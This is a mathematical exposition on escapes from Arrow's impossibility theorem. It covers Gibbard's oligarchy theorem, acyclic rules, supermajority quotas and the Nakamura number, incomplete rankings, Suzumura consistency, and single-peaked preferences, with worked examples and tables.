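One might hope for a rule that is more decisive and still quasi-transitive. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014) responds to Frederic Schick's proposal to escape Arrow's theorem by letting social indifference be intransitive. Gibbard had reached the result decades earlier. According to *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper* (Weymark, 2014), the paper on independence and fixity contains the same conclusion and began as work for a 1968–69 seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Sen taught.

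Suppose there are at least three alternatives and finitely many people, who may have any weak orders. If a rule satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence and always returns a complete, quasi-transitive relation, then there is exactly one group G with these two powers:

- If all members of G strictly prefer x to y, the collective relation ranks x strictly above y.
- If any member of G strictly prefers x to y, the collective relation ranks x at least as high as y.

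When two members of G have opposite strict preferences about a pair, the pair must tie, whatever everyone else prefers. Gibbard calls this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule that let a single member of the old Polish parliament block its decisions. In the earlier oligarchies, where the collective relation had to be transitive but could be incomplete, such a pair was left unranked instead.

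Weymark's proof starts from the smallest decisive group. Weak Pareto makes the group of all people decisive, and since there are finitely many of them, some decisive group G has as few members as possible. Suppose that some members of G strictly prefer x to y, and call them A. We want to show that the collective relation cannot put y strictly above x. Keep everyone's comparison of x and y as it is, and add a third alternative w in the following positions:

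| People | Position of w |
|---|---|
| Members of A | below x and above y |
| Other members of G | below both x and y |
| Everyone outside G | above both x and y |

1. All members of G strictly prefer x to w, so x beats w.
2. If y beat x, then y would also beat w by quasi-transitivity.
3. The only people who prefer y to w are the members of G outside A. Everyone else strictly prefers w.
4. By the contagion lemma, a coalition that prevails on one pair against everyone else's opposition is decisive for all pairs.
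5. So the members of G outside A would form a decisive group smaller than G, which is impossible.

Therefore y does not beat x, and by completeness x ranks at least as high as y. (If A is all of G, x beats y simply because G is decisive.)

Full transitivity changes step 2. A tie between x and y would be enough to put y above w, because x beats w. The same contradiction would follow, so x would have to beat y whenever even one member of G preferred x to y. Two members with opposite preferences cannot both get their way, so G would have only one member, a dictator. This is why, as Piggins observes, Arrow's theorem follows easily from Gibbard's once we strengthen quasi-transitivity to transitivity.

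Gibbard considered the oligarchy a "vastly unsatisfactory system". Most people's preferences count only when the oligarchs are indifferent if the oligarchy is small, and ties are common if it is large. If the oligarchs have independent linear orders and every order is equally likely, the chance that the group ranks a given pair strictly is one in two with two oligarchs, one in four with three, and one in 512 with ten. Under anonymity, the oligarchy must include everyone. If we also strengthen the Pareto condition so that one strict preference is enough when nobody objects, the only rule left is Weymark's version of the Pareto extension rule. Sen proved this first, and Weymark gives a new proof using Gibbard's theorem.

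### Conditions stronger than quasi-transitivity

Some conditions lie between quasi-transitivity and transitivity. The best known is the semiorder, which describes the preferences of someone who notices only differences above a fixed size. The coffee drinker from earlier, for example, might prefer one cup to another only if it has at least 50 fewer grains of sugar. We can place the alternatives in a semiorder on a scale so that one is strictly better than another exactly when it is more than one threshold higher. Indifference need not be transitive, so semiorders seem to avoid the requirement that made transitivity too demanding.

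Even so, Blair and Pollak (1979) prove in *Collective rationality and dictatorship* that requiring the collective relation to be a semiorder again implies a dictator. Earlier authors had asserted this, but one gave no proof and another gave an incorrect one. The result also corrects Sen's claim that Arrow's conclusion depends crucially on full transitivity.

With four alternatives, the result follows easily from Gibbard's theorem. Suppose a rule has at least two oligarchs, one reporting wxyz and another xyzw, and everyone else reports one of these two orders. Everyone prefers x to y and y to z, so the group does too. But the two oligarchs disagree about how w compares with each of the others, so w ties with all three. On a scale with a fixed threshold, x would be more than one threshold above y, and y more than one above z. Then x would be more than two thresholds above z, so w could not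 be within one threshold of both x and z, as the ties require. The collective relation is therefore not a semiorder, and the rule can have only one oligarch.

With three alternatives, this argument fails because every complete, quasi-transitive relation on three alternatives is a semiorder.

Blair and Pollak conclude more broadly that, in a certain sense, any requirement stronger than quasi-transitivity leads to dictatorship. A stronger requirement must exclude some pattern of ties that quasi-transitivity allows. If two oligarchs can create that pattern by disagreeing, no rule with two or more oligarchs meets the requirement.

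### What changes when only cycles are forbidden

Under acyclicity, x and z can tie even when x beats y and y beats z. The contagion lemma therefore no longer holds, and different pairs can have different winning coalitions.

For example, a committee of at least three people could decide between w and x by majority vote and use the Pareto extension rule for every other pair. No cycle can occur, because at most one link could depend on the majority vote, and everyone would have to agree with every other link. Any member of that majority would then agree with the whole cycle, which is impossible for someone with a transitive ranking.

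This rule satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence, and no single person can block a majority decision between w and x. Gibbard's conclusion therefore does not extend to acyclic rules. But the rule is not very attractive, because with ten alternatives every member can still block a strict preference on 44 of the 45 pairs.

In 1972, Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that such exceptions disappear if the rule must also be positively responsive, meaning that one person's change of mind is enough to break a tie. Their theorem, which Ferejohn and Grether (1977) restate in *Some new impossibility theorems*, also assumes weak Pareto, pairwise independence, an unrestricted domain, and a complete and acyclic collective relation. Under these conditions, with at least three alternatives and four people, somebody must have a veto over every pair.

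Positive responsiveness partly replaces quasi-transitivity in Gibbard's proof. If x beats y and y beats z, acyclicity and completeness imply that x ranks at least as high as z. Positive responsiveness then ensures that x beats z if one more person moves in favour of x. A coalition's power over one pair of alternatives therefore still extends to other pairs, but each extension may require another voter's support.

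With only three people, there is too little room for this argument. Consider the following rule for three alternatives:

- A majority of those with a strict preference decides between x and y, and an equal split is a tie.
- z beats x if somebody prefers z and nobody prefers x.
- x beats z if somebody prefers x and at least one other person finds x at least as good as z.
- Otherwise x and z tie, and the rule compares y with z in the same way as x with z.

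When nobody is indifferent, x needs two votes to beat z, but z needs three to beat x. The rule is acyclic and positively responsive, and nobody can block the majority's decision between x and y. But it isn't neutral, because it puts z at a disadvantage.

Positive responsiveness is a strong condition even for larger groups, because it excludes every rule that requires a clear margin before ranking one alternative above another. Duggan (2016), in *Limits of acyclic voting*, proves a similar theorem with a much weaker condition, which requires a tie to break only when roughly a third of all voters reverse their preferences in the same direction. With at least three alternatives, an acyclic rule that meets this condition and the independence and Pareto conditions still gives somebody a veto.

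### More alternatives than people

Even without any condition on how easily ties break, an acyclic rule must give individuals extensive blocking power when there are many alternatives. Suppose there are three people, and extra support for a comparison never counts against it. Suppose person 1 cannot block "x over y", person 2 cannot block "y over z", and person 3 cannot block "z over x". Each of these comparisons then wins if the other two people support it. Let person 1 report yzx, person 2 zxy and person 3 xyz. Each person rejects only the comparison they cannot block, so all three comparisons win and form Condorcet's cycle. An acyclic rule must therefore let at least one of the three people block the comparison assigned to them.

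The same argument applies to n people and any cycle of n alternatives, however we assign the people to its links. Adding alternatives creates more such cycles, and in each one someone must have a veto over at least one link.

In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) study acyclic rules that satisfy Arrow's unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and pairwise independence. They prove that if alternatives outnumber people, someone can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions, which depends on how many people and alternatives there are. As the number of alternatives grows without limit, the share of all pairs that some person can veto approaches one. A constitution can exempt a few pairs from that person's veto, as the rule with one majority vote does, but when there are many alternatives, these exemptions cover only a small fraction of the decisions.

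A neutral rule treats every pair of alternatives alike, so a voter who has a veto over one comparison has a veto over all of them. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, describe a theorem that Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 for acyclic, neutral and pairwise independent rules under which extra support never harms an alternative. If we divide the voters into no more groups than there are alternatives, at least one group can block any comparison that all its members oppose. The cycle argument shows why when we apply it to groups instead of individual voters. If there are at least as many alternatives as voters, each group can consist of one person, so at least one voter has a veto over every comparison.

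Holliday and Pacuit add that this theorem needs only a weaker condition than acyclicity, namely that every profile leaves at least one alternative unbeaten. A group that wants only a winner, not a ranking, therefore faces the same vetoes.

According to Brandl and Brandt, Sen concluded in 1995 that arbitrary power persists in some form as long as we require any regularity, even just the absence of cycles. His conclusion fits the theorems about long lists of alternatives, though an equal veto for everyone is better described as paralysis than as arbitrary power. It fits less well when many voters choose among a few alternatives. If we divide the voters in a five-candidate election into five equal groups, Blau and Deb's theorem implies that one group has a veto. Under an anonymous rule, any fifth of the electorate then has a veto, but an individual voter doesn't necessarily have one.

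### Supermajorities

The simplest rules of this kind require a supermajority. Alternative x beats y if at least q of the n voters strictly prefer x to y, where the quota q is more than n/2. If neither alternative reaches the quota, they tie. The collective relation is complete, and the rule treats all voters and all pairs alike.

To find how high the quota must be to exclude cycles, we can extend the earlier count of votes in a three-way cycle. In a cycle of k alternatives, each voter supports at most k − 1 of the k links, so the links receive at most n(k − 1) votes in total. Each needs at least q votes, so a cycle requires

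kq ≤ n(k − 1), or q ≤ n(k − 1)/k.

For k = 3, this is the two-thirds limit on three-way cycles. The fraction (k − 1)/k increases with k, so the limit is highest for the longest possible cycle. With m alternatives, that cycle contains all m of them, so a quota greater than n(m − 1)/m excludes all cycles.

With 100 voters, the lowest quota that rules out a cycle on four alternatives is 76. A cycle can still occur at a quota of 75, as the rankings wxyz, xyzw, yzwx and zwxy from the earlier four-voter example show. If 25 people hold each ranking, every link in the cycle wins by 75 to 25.

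A fixed quota counts indifferent voters the same as opponents. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, use similar rotated rankings to study rules that compare supporters directly with opponents. Such rules exclude cycles if x can beat y only when its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than m − 1 to one. They leave the other pairs unranked, but calling those pairs tied would not create a cycle of strict preferences. With three alternatives, 45 people could then carry a proposal against 15 opponents while 40 were indifferent, even though a quota would require 67 votes. When nobody is indifferent, the two requirements are equivalent.

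### The Nakamura number

In 1979, the Japanese game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura generalized this calculation to any rule defined by a single list of winning coalitions, where x beats y exactly when all members of some winning coalition strictly prefer x. The 2011 paper *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* describes the Nakamura number as critical to the study of rules with acyclic social preferences.

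The Nakamura number is the size of the smallest collection of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them. If some person belongs to every winning coalition, no such collection exists and the number is infinite. Under majority rule with five voters, the number is three, because any two winning coalitions share a member but {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4} have no member common to all three.

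For a quota q below n, a winning coalition leaves out at most n − q voters. A collection of winning coalitions has no common member only if every voter is missing from at least one of them. This takes at least n/(n − q) coalitions, so the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up. With 100 voters and a quota of 75, it is 100/25 = 4.

By Nakamura's theorem, if there are finitely many people and alternatives, the rule is acyclic on every profile exactly when there are fewer alternatives than this number. We assume that any two winning coalitions share a member, so x and y cannot beat each other at once. The proof has two parts.

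If there are fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number, a cycle would have fewer links than that number. A winning coalition would support each link, so these coalitions would share a member. That person would support every link and so have cyclic preferences, which is impossible.

If there are at least as many alternatives as the Nakamura number, the collective preference can cycle. To construct a cycle, we take a smallest collection of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them, arrange the same number of alternatives in a cycle, and assign one coalition to each link. Every voter is missing from at least one coalition, and so can hold a ranking that rejects only one such coalition's link. Every coalition's members then all support its own link, which produces the cycle. Any remaining alternatives can go at the bottom of everyone's ranking.

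Transitivity requires the overlap of two winning coalitions to be a winning coalition itself. Acyclicity requires only that a limited number of winning coalitions share at least one member. Under the earlier rule that needed voters 1 and 2 and at least one other, those two voters belong to every winning coalition, so the Nakamura number is infinite and no cycle can occur on any list of alternatives. But they cannot win alone, so the rule does not preserve transitivity.

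The following table gives the lowest quota that rules out cycles among 100 voters. The last column gives the smallest number of voters who can block a strict preference.

| Alternatives | n(m − 1)/m | Lowest safe quota | Nakamura number at that quota | Smallest blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 67 | 4 | 34 |
| 4 | 75 | 76 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 80 | 81 | 6 | 20 |
| 10 | 90 | 91 | 12 | 10 |

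The quota of 91 is safe for eleven alternatives as well as ten, because it must be a whole number. With 100 or more alternatives, the only safe quota is 100, and the rule becomes the Pareto extension rule.

A quota of 67 is compatible with equal treatment and gives no individual a veto, so among three alternatives it avoids most of the objections to oligarchies. It is also near the limit of Duggan's theorem. An alternative with 34 votes ties with its rival and needs another 33, about a third of the electorate, to win. But the rule treats a 66 to 34 vote as a tie, so if the existing policy continues after a tie, a minority of 34 can protect it.

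The right quota also depends on the number of alternatives, which may change. Suppose a legislature of 100 members adopts a quota of 67 because it has three proposals. A member who introduces a fourth can then create a cycle in which every proposal loses to another by 75 to 25. Raising the quota to 76 would prevent this, but it would also reduce the number of members needed to block a decision from 34 to 25.

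### When alternatives can be mixed

If a group can also choose mixtures of the alternatives, it may find an unbeaten option even when majority preferences cycle.

In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates choose among four ways of dividing a budget. Three of the proposals form a majority cycle: x beats y by 70 to 30, y beats z by 55 to 45, and z beats x by 55 to 45. The fourth loses to both x and z by 90 to 10. But the delegates could also adopt a budget that is one-sixth x, one-sixth y and two-thirds z.

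To compare mixtures, Brandl and Brandt treat the shares as probabilities. Each delegate imagines drawing one proposal from each mixture and prefers the mixture that is more likely to supply the better one. The majority margins then combine in proportion to the shares. Against x, the y part of the compromise loses by 40 votes and the z part wins by 10, which gives

(1/6)(−40) + (2/3)(10) = 0.

The compromise therefore ties with x. It also ties with y and z, beats the fourth proposal, and does not lose to any mixture of the four. Brandl and Brandt prove that this method is the only one in their setting that treats people alike and satisfies versions of Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions.

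The method doesn't restrict how people rank the original proposals, but it requires them to compare mixtures in this way. A person's comparisons of mixtures can be cyclic even if their ranking of the proposals is transitive. The method also requires something divisible, such as money, time or the probability of winning a lottery. A committee that must appoint one of three candidates without drawing lots still has to choose someone whom a majority would replace with another candidate.

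## Rankings with gaps: giving up completeness

A complete but only quasi-transitive rule turns most disagreements into ties. We can instead keep full transitivity and leave the disputed pairs unranked. This again produces an oligarchy, but leaving pairs unranked allows some rules that ties would exclude.

### Tied and unranked pairs

A tie is a judgment that two alternatives are equally good, whereas an unranked pair reflects the absence of any judgment. Holliday and Kelley (2020) explain in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice* that small improvements affect the two differently. Suppose a council is comparing a library with a swimming pool when an architect finds a cheaper way to build the same library. If the original plans were tied, the cheaper library must be better than the pool, but if they were unranked, the cheaper library and the pool may still be unranked.

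Let x be the cheaper library, y the original library and z the pool, and suppose two council members have the rankings xyz and zxy. The intersection rule ranks x over y and leaves z unranked against both, and the resulting ranking is transitive. The Pareto extension rule ties z with both x and y, so transitivity would require x and y to tie, but both members prefer x to y.

Arrow defended completeness by arguing that some choice has to be made. Holliday and Kelley (2021) reply in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* that a group can choose among the alternatives that nothing beats, here x and z. A transitive relation on a finite list always has at least one such alternative. A complete relation doesn't guarantee a single winner either, because several alternatives may tie for first place.

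Treating every unranked pair as a tie leaves the same alternatives unbeaten, but it may change what the group should do next. The group can reasonably settle a tie by drawing lots, but it may need to deliberate more if it has failed to compare two plans.

### Weymark's theorem

Weymark drops completeness from Arrow's theorem and keeps the other conditions. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and finitely many people, who may have any weak orders. If a rule satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence and always returns a reflexive and transitive relation, there is exactly one group G with these two powers:

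- If all members of G strictly prefer x to y, the collective relation ranks x strictly above y.
- If any member of G strictly prefers x to y, the collective relation does not rank y at least as high as x.

When two members of G have opposite strict preferences, neither alternative can rank at least as high as the other, so the pair is unranked. Under Gibbard's theorem, the same disagreement produces a tie.

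The proof uses the same profile as the proof of Gibbard's theorem, in which x beats a third alternative w and y cannot beat w. If y ranked at least as high as x, full transitivity would put y strictly above w, which is impossible. Completeness would then force x strictly above y, which leads to Arrow's dictator, but without completeness x and y can stay unranked relative to each other.

Endriss and Grandi's oligarchy theorem assumes edge independence. Weymark's needs only pairwise independence, but it does not fully determine the collective ranking when an oligarch is indifferent. Adding anonymity and the strong Pareto principle leaves only one rule, the intersection of the individual rankings. The strong Pareto principle requires that x rank at least as high as y if everyone finds it at least as good, and strictly higher if someone also strictly prefers it.

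Weymark notes that if nobody is indifferent, both kinds of oligarchy leave the same alternatives unbeaten. For the committee with the rankings wxyz, zwxy and yzwx, the intersection ranks only w over x. It therefore leaves w, y and z unbeaten, as the Pareto extension rule does.

Dropping the Pareto condition as well adds little of value. In their note on Murakami's theorems, Holliday and Kelley require only that, for any two alternatives, the rule ranks the first strictly above the second in some profile. A pairwise independent rule that always returns a transitive relation must then always adopt unanimous strict preferences, always reverse them, or always leave the pair unranked. One rule of the last kind adopts person 2's strict preferences on pairs that person 1 finds equally good and leaves all other pairs unranked.

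They also consider regularity, which requires gaps to behave differently from ties. Whenever x and y are unranked, some third alternative, like the cheaper library, must be strictly better or worse than one of them and unranked against the other. With finitely many people, this condition means there must again be a dictator or an inverse dictator. Two oligarchs with opposite linear orders would leave every pair unranked, so no third alternative could be strictly better or worse than x or y.

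### How much of the ranking remains

The earlier calculation for five people extends to any number. If n people have independent linear orders and every order is equally likely, the intersection rule ranks a given pair with probability

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

The following table shows what this means for a list of ten alternatives.

| People | Chance that a given pair is ranked | Average number of ranked pairs | Average number of unbeaten alternatives |
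|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 22.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.09 | 9.9 |

With ten people, the collective relation is empty more than 90% of the time. The same numbers apply to an oligarchy if we count only its members. This illustrates the trade-off Weymark describes between sharing power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible.

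Even if each of ten people independently prefers x to y with probability 0.9, they all agree only about 35% of the time.

Gaps are easier to accept when the aim is to compare policies under a few similar ethical views. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) argue that completeness is often too demanding in practice, citing global environmental policy and pandemic response, where people disagree about how much weight to give inequality. A partial ranking can still rule out a policy that is worse than another on every view under consideration.

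### When people's own rankings have gaps

Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, let individuals leave pairs unranked too. Someone who wants a cheap but large apartment, for example, may be unable to compare 80 square metres for 100,000 euros with 50 square metres for 60,000.

Under the intersection rule, a person who cannot compare x and y prevents the group from ranking them, just as a disagreement would. If ten people independently rank the pair, each equally likely to prefer either alternative, the chance of a collective ranking is 1 in 512. It falls to about 1 in 1,470 if each person has a 0.1 probability of leaving the pair unranked.

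A committee might therefore want to ignore gaps, and rank x over y whenever somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y, but this rule can produce a Condorcet cycle. Suppose the first person's only comparison is "x over y", the second's is "y over z" and the third's is "z over x". Each of these relations is transitive, and no two people disagree about any pair, but the collective relation ranks x over y, y over z and z over x.

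Pini and colleagues also call someone a weak dictator if, whenever that person strictly prefers one alternative to another, the group either adopts that preference or leaves the pair unranked. With at least two people, the intersection rule has no dictator, but everyone is a weak dictator. Their theorem applies to rules for at least two people and three alternatives that satisfy weak Pareto and pairwise independence and always produce a transitive group ranking. Such a rule must have a weak dictator if, in every ranking it produces, either all the unbeaten alternatives tie or all the alternatives that beat nothing tie.

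Endriss and Grandi show that edge independence leads to a full dictator even if the individual relations must also meet this requirement about the top or bottom. Without the requirement, the available rules are again exactly the oligarchies. So allowing gaps in individual rankings doesn't yield a better edge-independent rule.

### Suzumura consistency

A group that accepts gaps might also give up transitivity and require only that its comparisons never conflict. In 1976, the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed such a condition, now called Suzumura consistency. It rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons that contains a strict preference. In symbols, if x₁Rx₂, x₂Rx₃, …, xₖ₋₁Rxₖ, then xₖPx₁ does not hold.

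Consistency is weaker than transitivity and stronger than acyclicity, which forbids only cycles made up entirely of strict preferences. It neither implies nor follows from quasi-transitivity:

| Relation | Quasi-transitive | Suzumura consistent |
|---|---|---|
| x over y, y over z, x and z unranked | no | yes |
| x level with y, y level with z, z over x | yes | no |

Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, explain the condition as protection against a "money pump". Someone who owns z and whose preferences follow the second relation in the table would exchange z for y and then y for x, since neither exchange makes them worse off. They would then pay a small amount to exchange x for z, leaving them with z again and less money.

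Suzumura proved that a relation can be extended to a weak order that keeps all its comparisons, including the strict ones, exactly when the relation is consistent. This strengthens Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem that transitivity is sufficient.

One direction has a short proof. If a weak order keeps all the comparisons x₁Rx₂, …, xₖ₋₁Rxₖ, then by transitivity it ranks x₁ at least as high as xₖ. It therefore cannot also keep xₖPx₁.

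For the other direction, suppose there are finitely many alternatives. We first add every comparison that follows from a chain. This never turns a strict preference xPy into a tie, because a chain from y back to x would complete a forbidden cycle. The enlarged relation is transitive, so some alternative is unbeaten. We put that alternative at the top, together with everything that ties with it, and repeat with the remaining alternatives. The result is a weak order that keeps every original comparison.

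For complete and reflexive relations, consistency is the same as transitivity. Suppose R is consistent and xRy and yRz hold, but xRz does not. If x and z are the same alternative, this contradicts reflexivity. Otherwise, completeness gives zRx, so zPx, and x, y and z form a forbidden cycle. Conversely, if R is transitive, then x₁Rx₂, …, xₖ₋₁Rxₖ imply x₁Rxₖ, which excludes xₖPx₁. Replacing transitivity with consistency therefore doesn't help with Arrow's theorem unless we also give up completeness.

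### The rules that consistency allows

Bossert and Suzumura identify every rule that always returns a reflexive and consistent relation and satisfies unrestricted domain, strong Pareto, anonymity and a form of neutrality that includes pairwise independence. Under such a rule, the ranking of x against y depends only on the number s of people who strictly prefer x and the number t who strictly prefer y. So we can describe the rule by listing the combinations of s and t for which it ranks x at least as high as y.

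With m alternatives, the list must contain every combination with t = 0. It may also contain any other combination in which s is greater than (m − 1)t, the condition that rules out cycles. Since s + t is at most n, this requires n to be greater than mt, and therefore greater than m. A group can therefore overrule some dissenters if it has more people than alternatives. Otherwise, the only available rule is the intersection.

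For ten people with independent random linear orders, the rule that ranks as many pairs as possible gives these results:

| Alternatives | Opponents the group can overrule | Chance that a given pair is ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% |
| 5 to 9 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0.2% |

The conditions also allow some strange rules. With seven people and three alternatives, a rule may rank x over y after a vote of five to two but leave them unranked after a vote of six to one. Requiring that extra support never hurt an alternative would exclude this rule.

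These rules need not be transitive. Suppose four people have the rankings xyz, xyz, zxy and yzx, and a three-to-one vote is enough to rank a pair. The group ranks x over y and y over z, but leaves x and z unranked because the vote on them is two to two. Leaving them unranked is consistent, but calling them tied would create a forbidden cycle. The only weak order that extends this relation is xyz.

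The group can't use such extensions to escape Arrow's theorem, because how an extension ranks two options depends on more than how people compare those two. If the same four people instead report xzy, yxz, zyx and zyx, their comparisons of x and z are unchanged. But now z beats y and y beats x, each by three to one, so the only extension is zyx.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, show that dropping anonymity does not remove the limit on the number of alternatives. They also weaken the Pareto condition, requiring only that the group sometimes have a strict preference, but they assume that extra support never hurts an alternative. If there are at least as many alternatives as people, any consistent, neutral and pairwise independent rule then gives someone a strong veto, meaning that whenever that person strictly prefers x to y, the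 group does not rank y at least as high as x. With fewer alternatives, a group can avoid this by ranking x over y whenever all but at most one person strictly prefer x to y.

### Gaps that depend on other alternatives

In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley relax pairwise independence as well as completeness. Under their "advantage-standard" model, x beats y if its advantage over y exceeds a standard. The advantage, which might be the majority margin, depends only on how people compare x and y, but the standard can depend on the rest of the profile. A change in people's views about a third option z can therefore remove a strict collective preference for x over y but cannot reverse it.

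Their main result is that some rules of this kind satisfy weak Pareto, treat people and alternatives equally, and give nobody a veto when there are at least three people. Some also return a transitive relation on every profile. One example uses covering, an idea from the game theorist Donald Gillies. An alternative x covers y if a majority prefers x to y and every alternative that beats x by majority also beats y. The rule ranks x strictly above y when x covers y, ties two alternatives when they win and lose against exactly the same alternatives, and leaves every other pair unranked.

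The strict part of this relation is transitive. Suppose x covers y and y covers z. Then x beats y, and everything that beats y also beats z, so x beats z. Anything that beats x also beats y, and therefore beats z, so x covers z.

When the majority preferences contain no cycles or ties, covering gives the same ranking as majority rule, so a vote of 51 to 49 can be enough to rank one alternative over another. On Condorcet's profile xyz, yzx and zxy, covering leaves every pair unranked. If the second and third voters move z to the bottom without changing how they compare x and y, the profile becomes xyz, yxz and xyz, and covering ranks x over y. It therefore violates pairwise independence.

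Relaxing only one of the two conditions is not enough. If the rule keeps full pairwise independence, the result is again Weymark's oligarchy. If it keeps completeness and transitivity, a 1987 theorem by Baigent applies. The theorem covers rules that satisfy weak Pareto and never reverse a strict collective preference between x and y unless someone changes their own comparison of the two. With at least four alternatives, any such rule gives somebody a veto.

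The distinction between ties and gaps matters here too. If the covering rule ranks x strictly above y, changes elsewhere in the profile can leave the two unranked but cannot make them tie. Holliday and Kelley prove that if we instead allow such changes to produce ties but not gaps, then with at least four alternatives, any transitive rule that satisfies weak Pareto must have a group whose members each hold a veto.

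The covering rule is least useful when majorities cycle. For the committee with the rankings wxyz, zwxy and yzwx, the only pair it ranks is w over x, just as with the intersection, so the committee still has to choose among w, y and z.

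## Profiles on which majority rule stays transitive

The remedies so far weaken other requirements on the rule or the collective relation, but still require the rule to handle every profile. We can instead restrict the domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow allowed for this, since a rule needs to handle only selfish preferences if people care only about their own consumption. On some restricted domains, simple majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions.

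### Single-peaked rankings

In 1948, Duncan Black studied committees that choose a quantity, such as a tax rate. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) remark in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that it would be odd for a member whose favourite rate is 20% to rank 70% second and 40% third. If we place the alternatives on a line, called an axis, a ranking is single-peaked on that axis when the alternatives get steadily worse as we move away from the favourite in either direction.

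Equivalently, of any three alternatives, the ranking never puts the middle one last. If it did, the favourite would lie on one side of the middle alternative, and the alternative on the other side would rank above the middle one despite being further from the favourite. Conversely, if a ranking puts a further alternative above a nearer one on the same side of the favourite, the nearer one lies between the favourite and the further one and ranks below both.

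A profile is single-peaked if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same axis. Here is an example with five voters and five tax rates.

| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% |
| 2 | 20%, 30%, 10%, 40%, 50% |
| 3 | 30%, 40%, 50%, 20%, 10% |
| 4 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 50% |
| 5 | 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% |

The 30% rate beats 20% and 40% by three votes to two, and it beats 10% and 50% by four to one. Among the others, 40% beats 20%, 10% and 50%; 20% beats 10% and 50%; and 10% beats 50%. The majority ranking is therefore 30%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 50%.

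Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and the profile is single-peaked, the majority relation is transitive. The top alternative is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when we line up the voters by their favourites.

To see why, let c be the median voter's favourite and a any alternative to its left. The median voter and everyone to the right of that voter have favourites at c or to its right, so they all prefer c to a. They are more than half of the voters, so c beats a. The same argument works for alternatives to the right of c. We then delete c and repeat. The remaining rankings are still single-peaked, because deleting an alternative cannot make a middle one last. So some alternative beats all the others that remain, and repeating this gives a complete ranking.

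In the example, voter 3 is the median voter and 30% wins. With 30% removed, the voters' favourites are 10%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 50%, so 40% comes second. With 40% also removed, the favourites are 10%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 50%, so the median is 20%, the favourite of voters 2 and 4. Because different voters occupy the median position at different stages, the majority ranking need not match any voter's ranking. For instance, the group ranks 50% last, although voter 3 ranks it third.

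Majority rule also satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence, and it has no dictator if every voter is sometimes outvoted. Arrow's theorem does not apply because its proof needs profiles that are not single-peaked. To show that the overlap of two winning coalitions must win, we gave different people the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. Each alternative comes last in one of these rankings, so whichever alternative is in the middle of the axis, one ranking puts it last, which single-peakedness forbids.

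A single voter whose ranking is not single-peaked can remove the guarantee of transitivity. In Condorcet's profile, xyz and yzx are both single-peaked on the axis x, y, z, and only the third voter's ranking, zxy, is not.

### Phantom voters

With an even number of voters, single-peakedness rules out cycles of strict majority preference, but ties can still make the majority relation intransitive. This happens in the earlier two-voter profile with the rankings zxy and yzx, which is single-peaked on the axis y, z, x.

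One repair uses an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980. We choose a ranking that is single-peaked on the same axis and add it to every profile as the vote of a "phantom" voter. The number of votes is now odd, so Black's theorem applies. If the phantom's ranking is zyx, then z beats y and y beats x, each by two to one, and z beats x unanimously, so the collective ranking is zyx.

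According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions. The phantom cannot overrule a unanimous electorate, because there are more real voters than phantoms. Pairwise independence holds because the phantom's ranking is the same in every profile. The rule treats all real voters alike, unlike a rule that gives a chair the casting vote. But it is not neutral, since whoever chooses the phantom's ranking decides which alternatives win ties.

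Suppose n voters have single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis and the group needs only a winner. Moulin used fixed positions on the axis, called phantoms, to describe the voting rules that give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. As Elkind and colleagues state the result, any such rule that also treats voters alike and never chooses an alternative that everyone likes less than another must select the median of the n voters' favourites and n − 1 phantoms. With five voters there are four phantoms. If two are at each end of the axis, the rule picks the ordinary median, which is 30% in the example. If all four are at 10%, it picks the lowest of the voters' favourites.

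Misreporting does not help, because a voter whose favourite lies to the left of the median can shift the median only by claiming a favourite to its right, which moves the result further from the voter's true favourite.

### Value restriction

In 1966, Sen proposed value restriction, a weaker condition that does not require an axis. A profile of linear orders satisfies it if, for any three alternatives, there is one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks third.

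Condorcet's profile violates this condition because each alternative comes first once, second once and third once. Without the ranking zxy, nobody ranks z first, x second or y third, and each of these facts alone satisfies the condition.

The six linear orders of x, y and z form two cycles:

| Cycle | Rankings |
|---|---|
| x over y, y over z, z over x | xyz, yzx, zxy |
| x over z, z over y, y over x | xzy, zyx, yxz |

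Forbidding one alternative from one position removes exactly one ranking from each row. For example, "nobody ranks y last" removes zxy and xzy. There are nine such restrictions and nine ways to pick one ranking from each row, so a profile is value-restricted exactly when, for every three alternatives, it lacks at least one ranking from each row.

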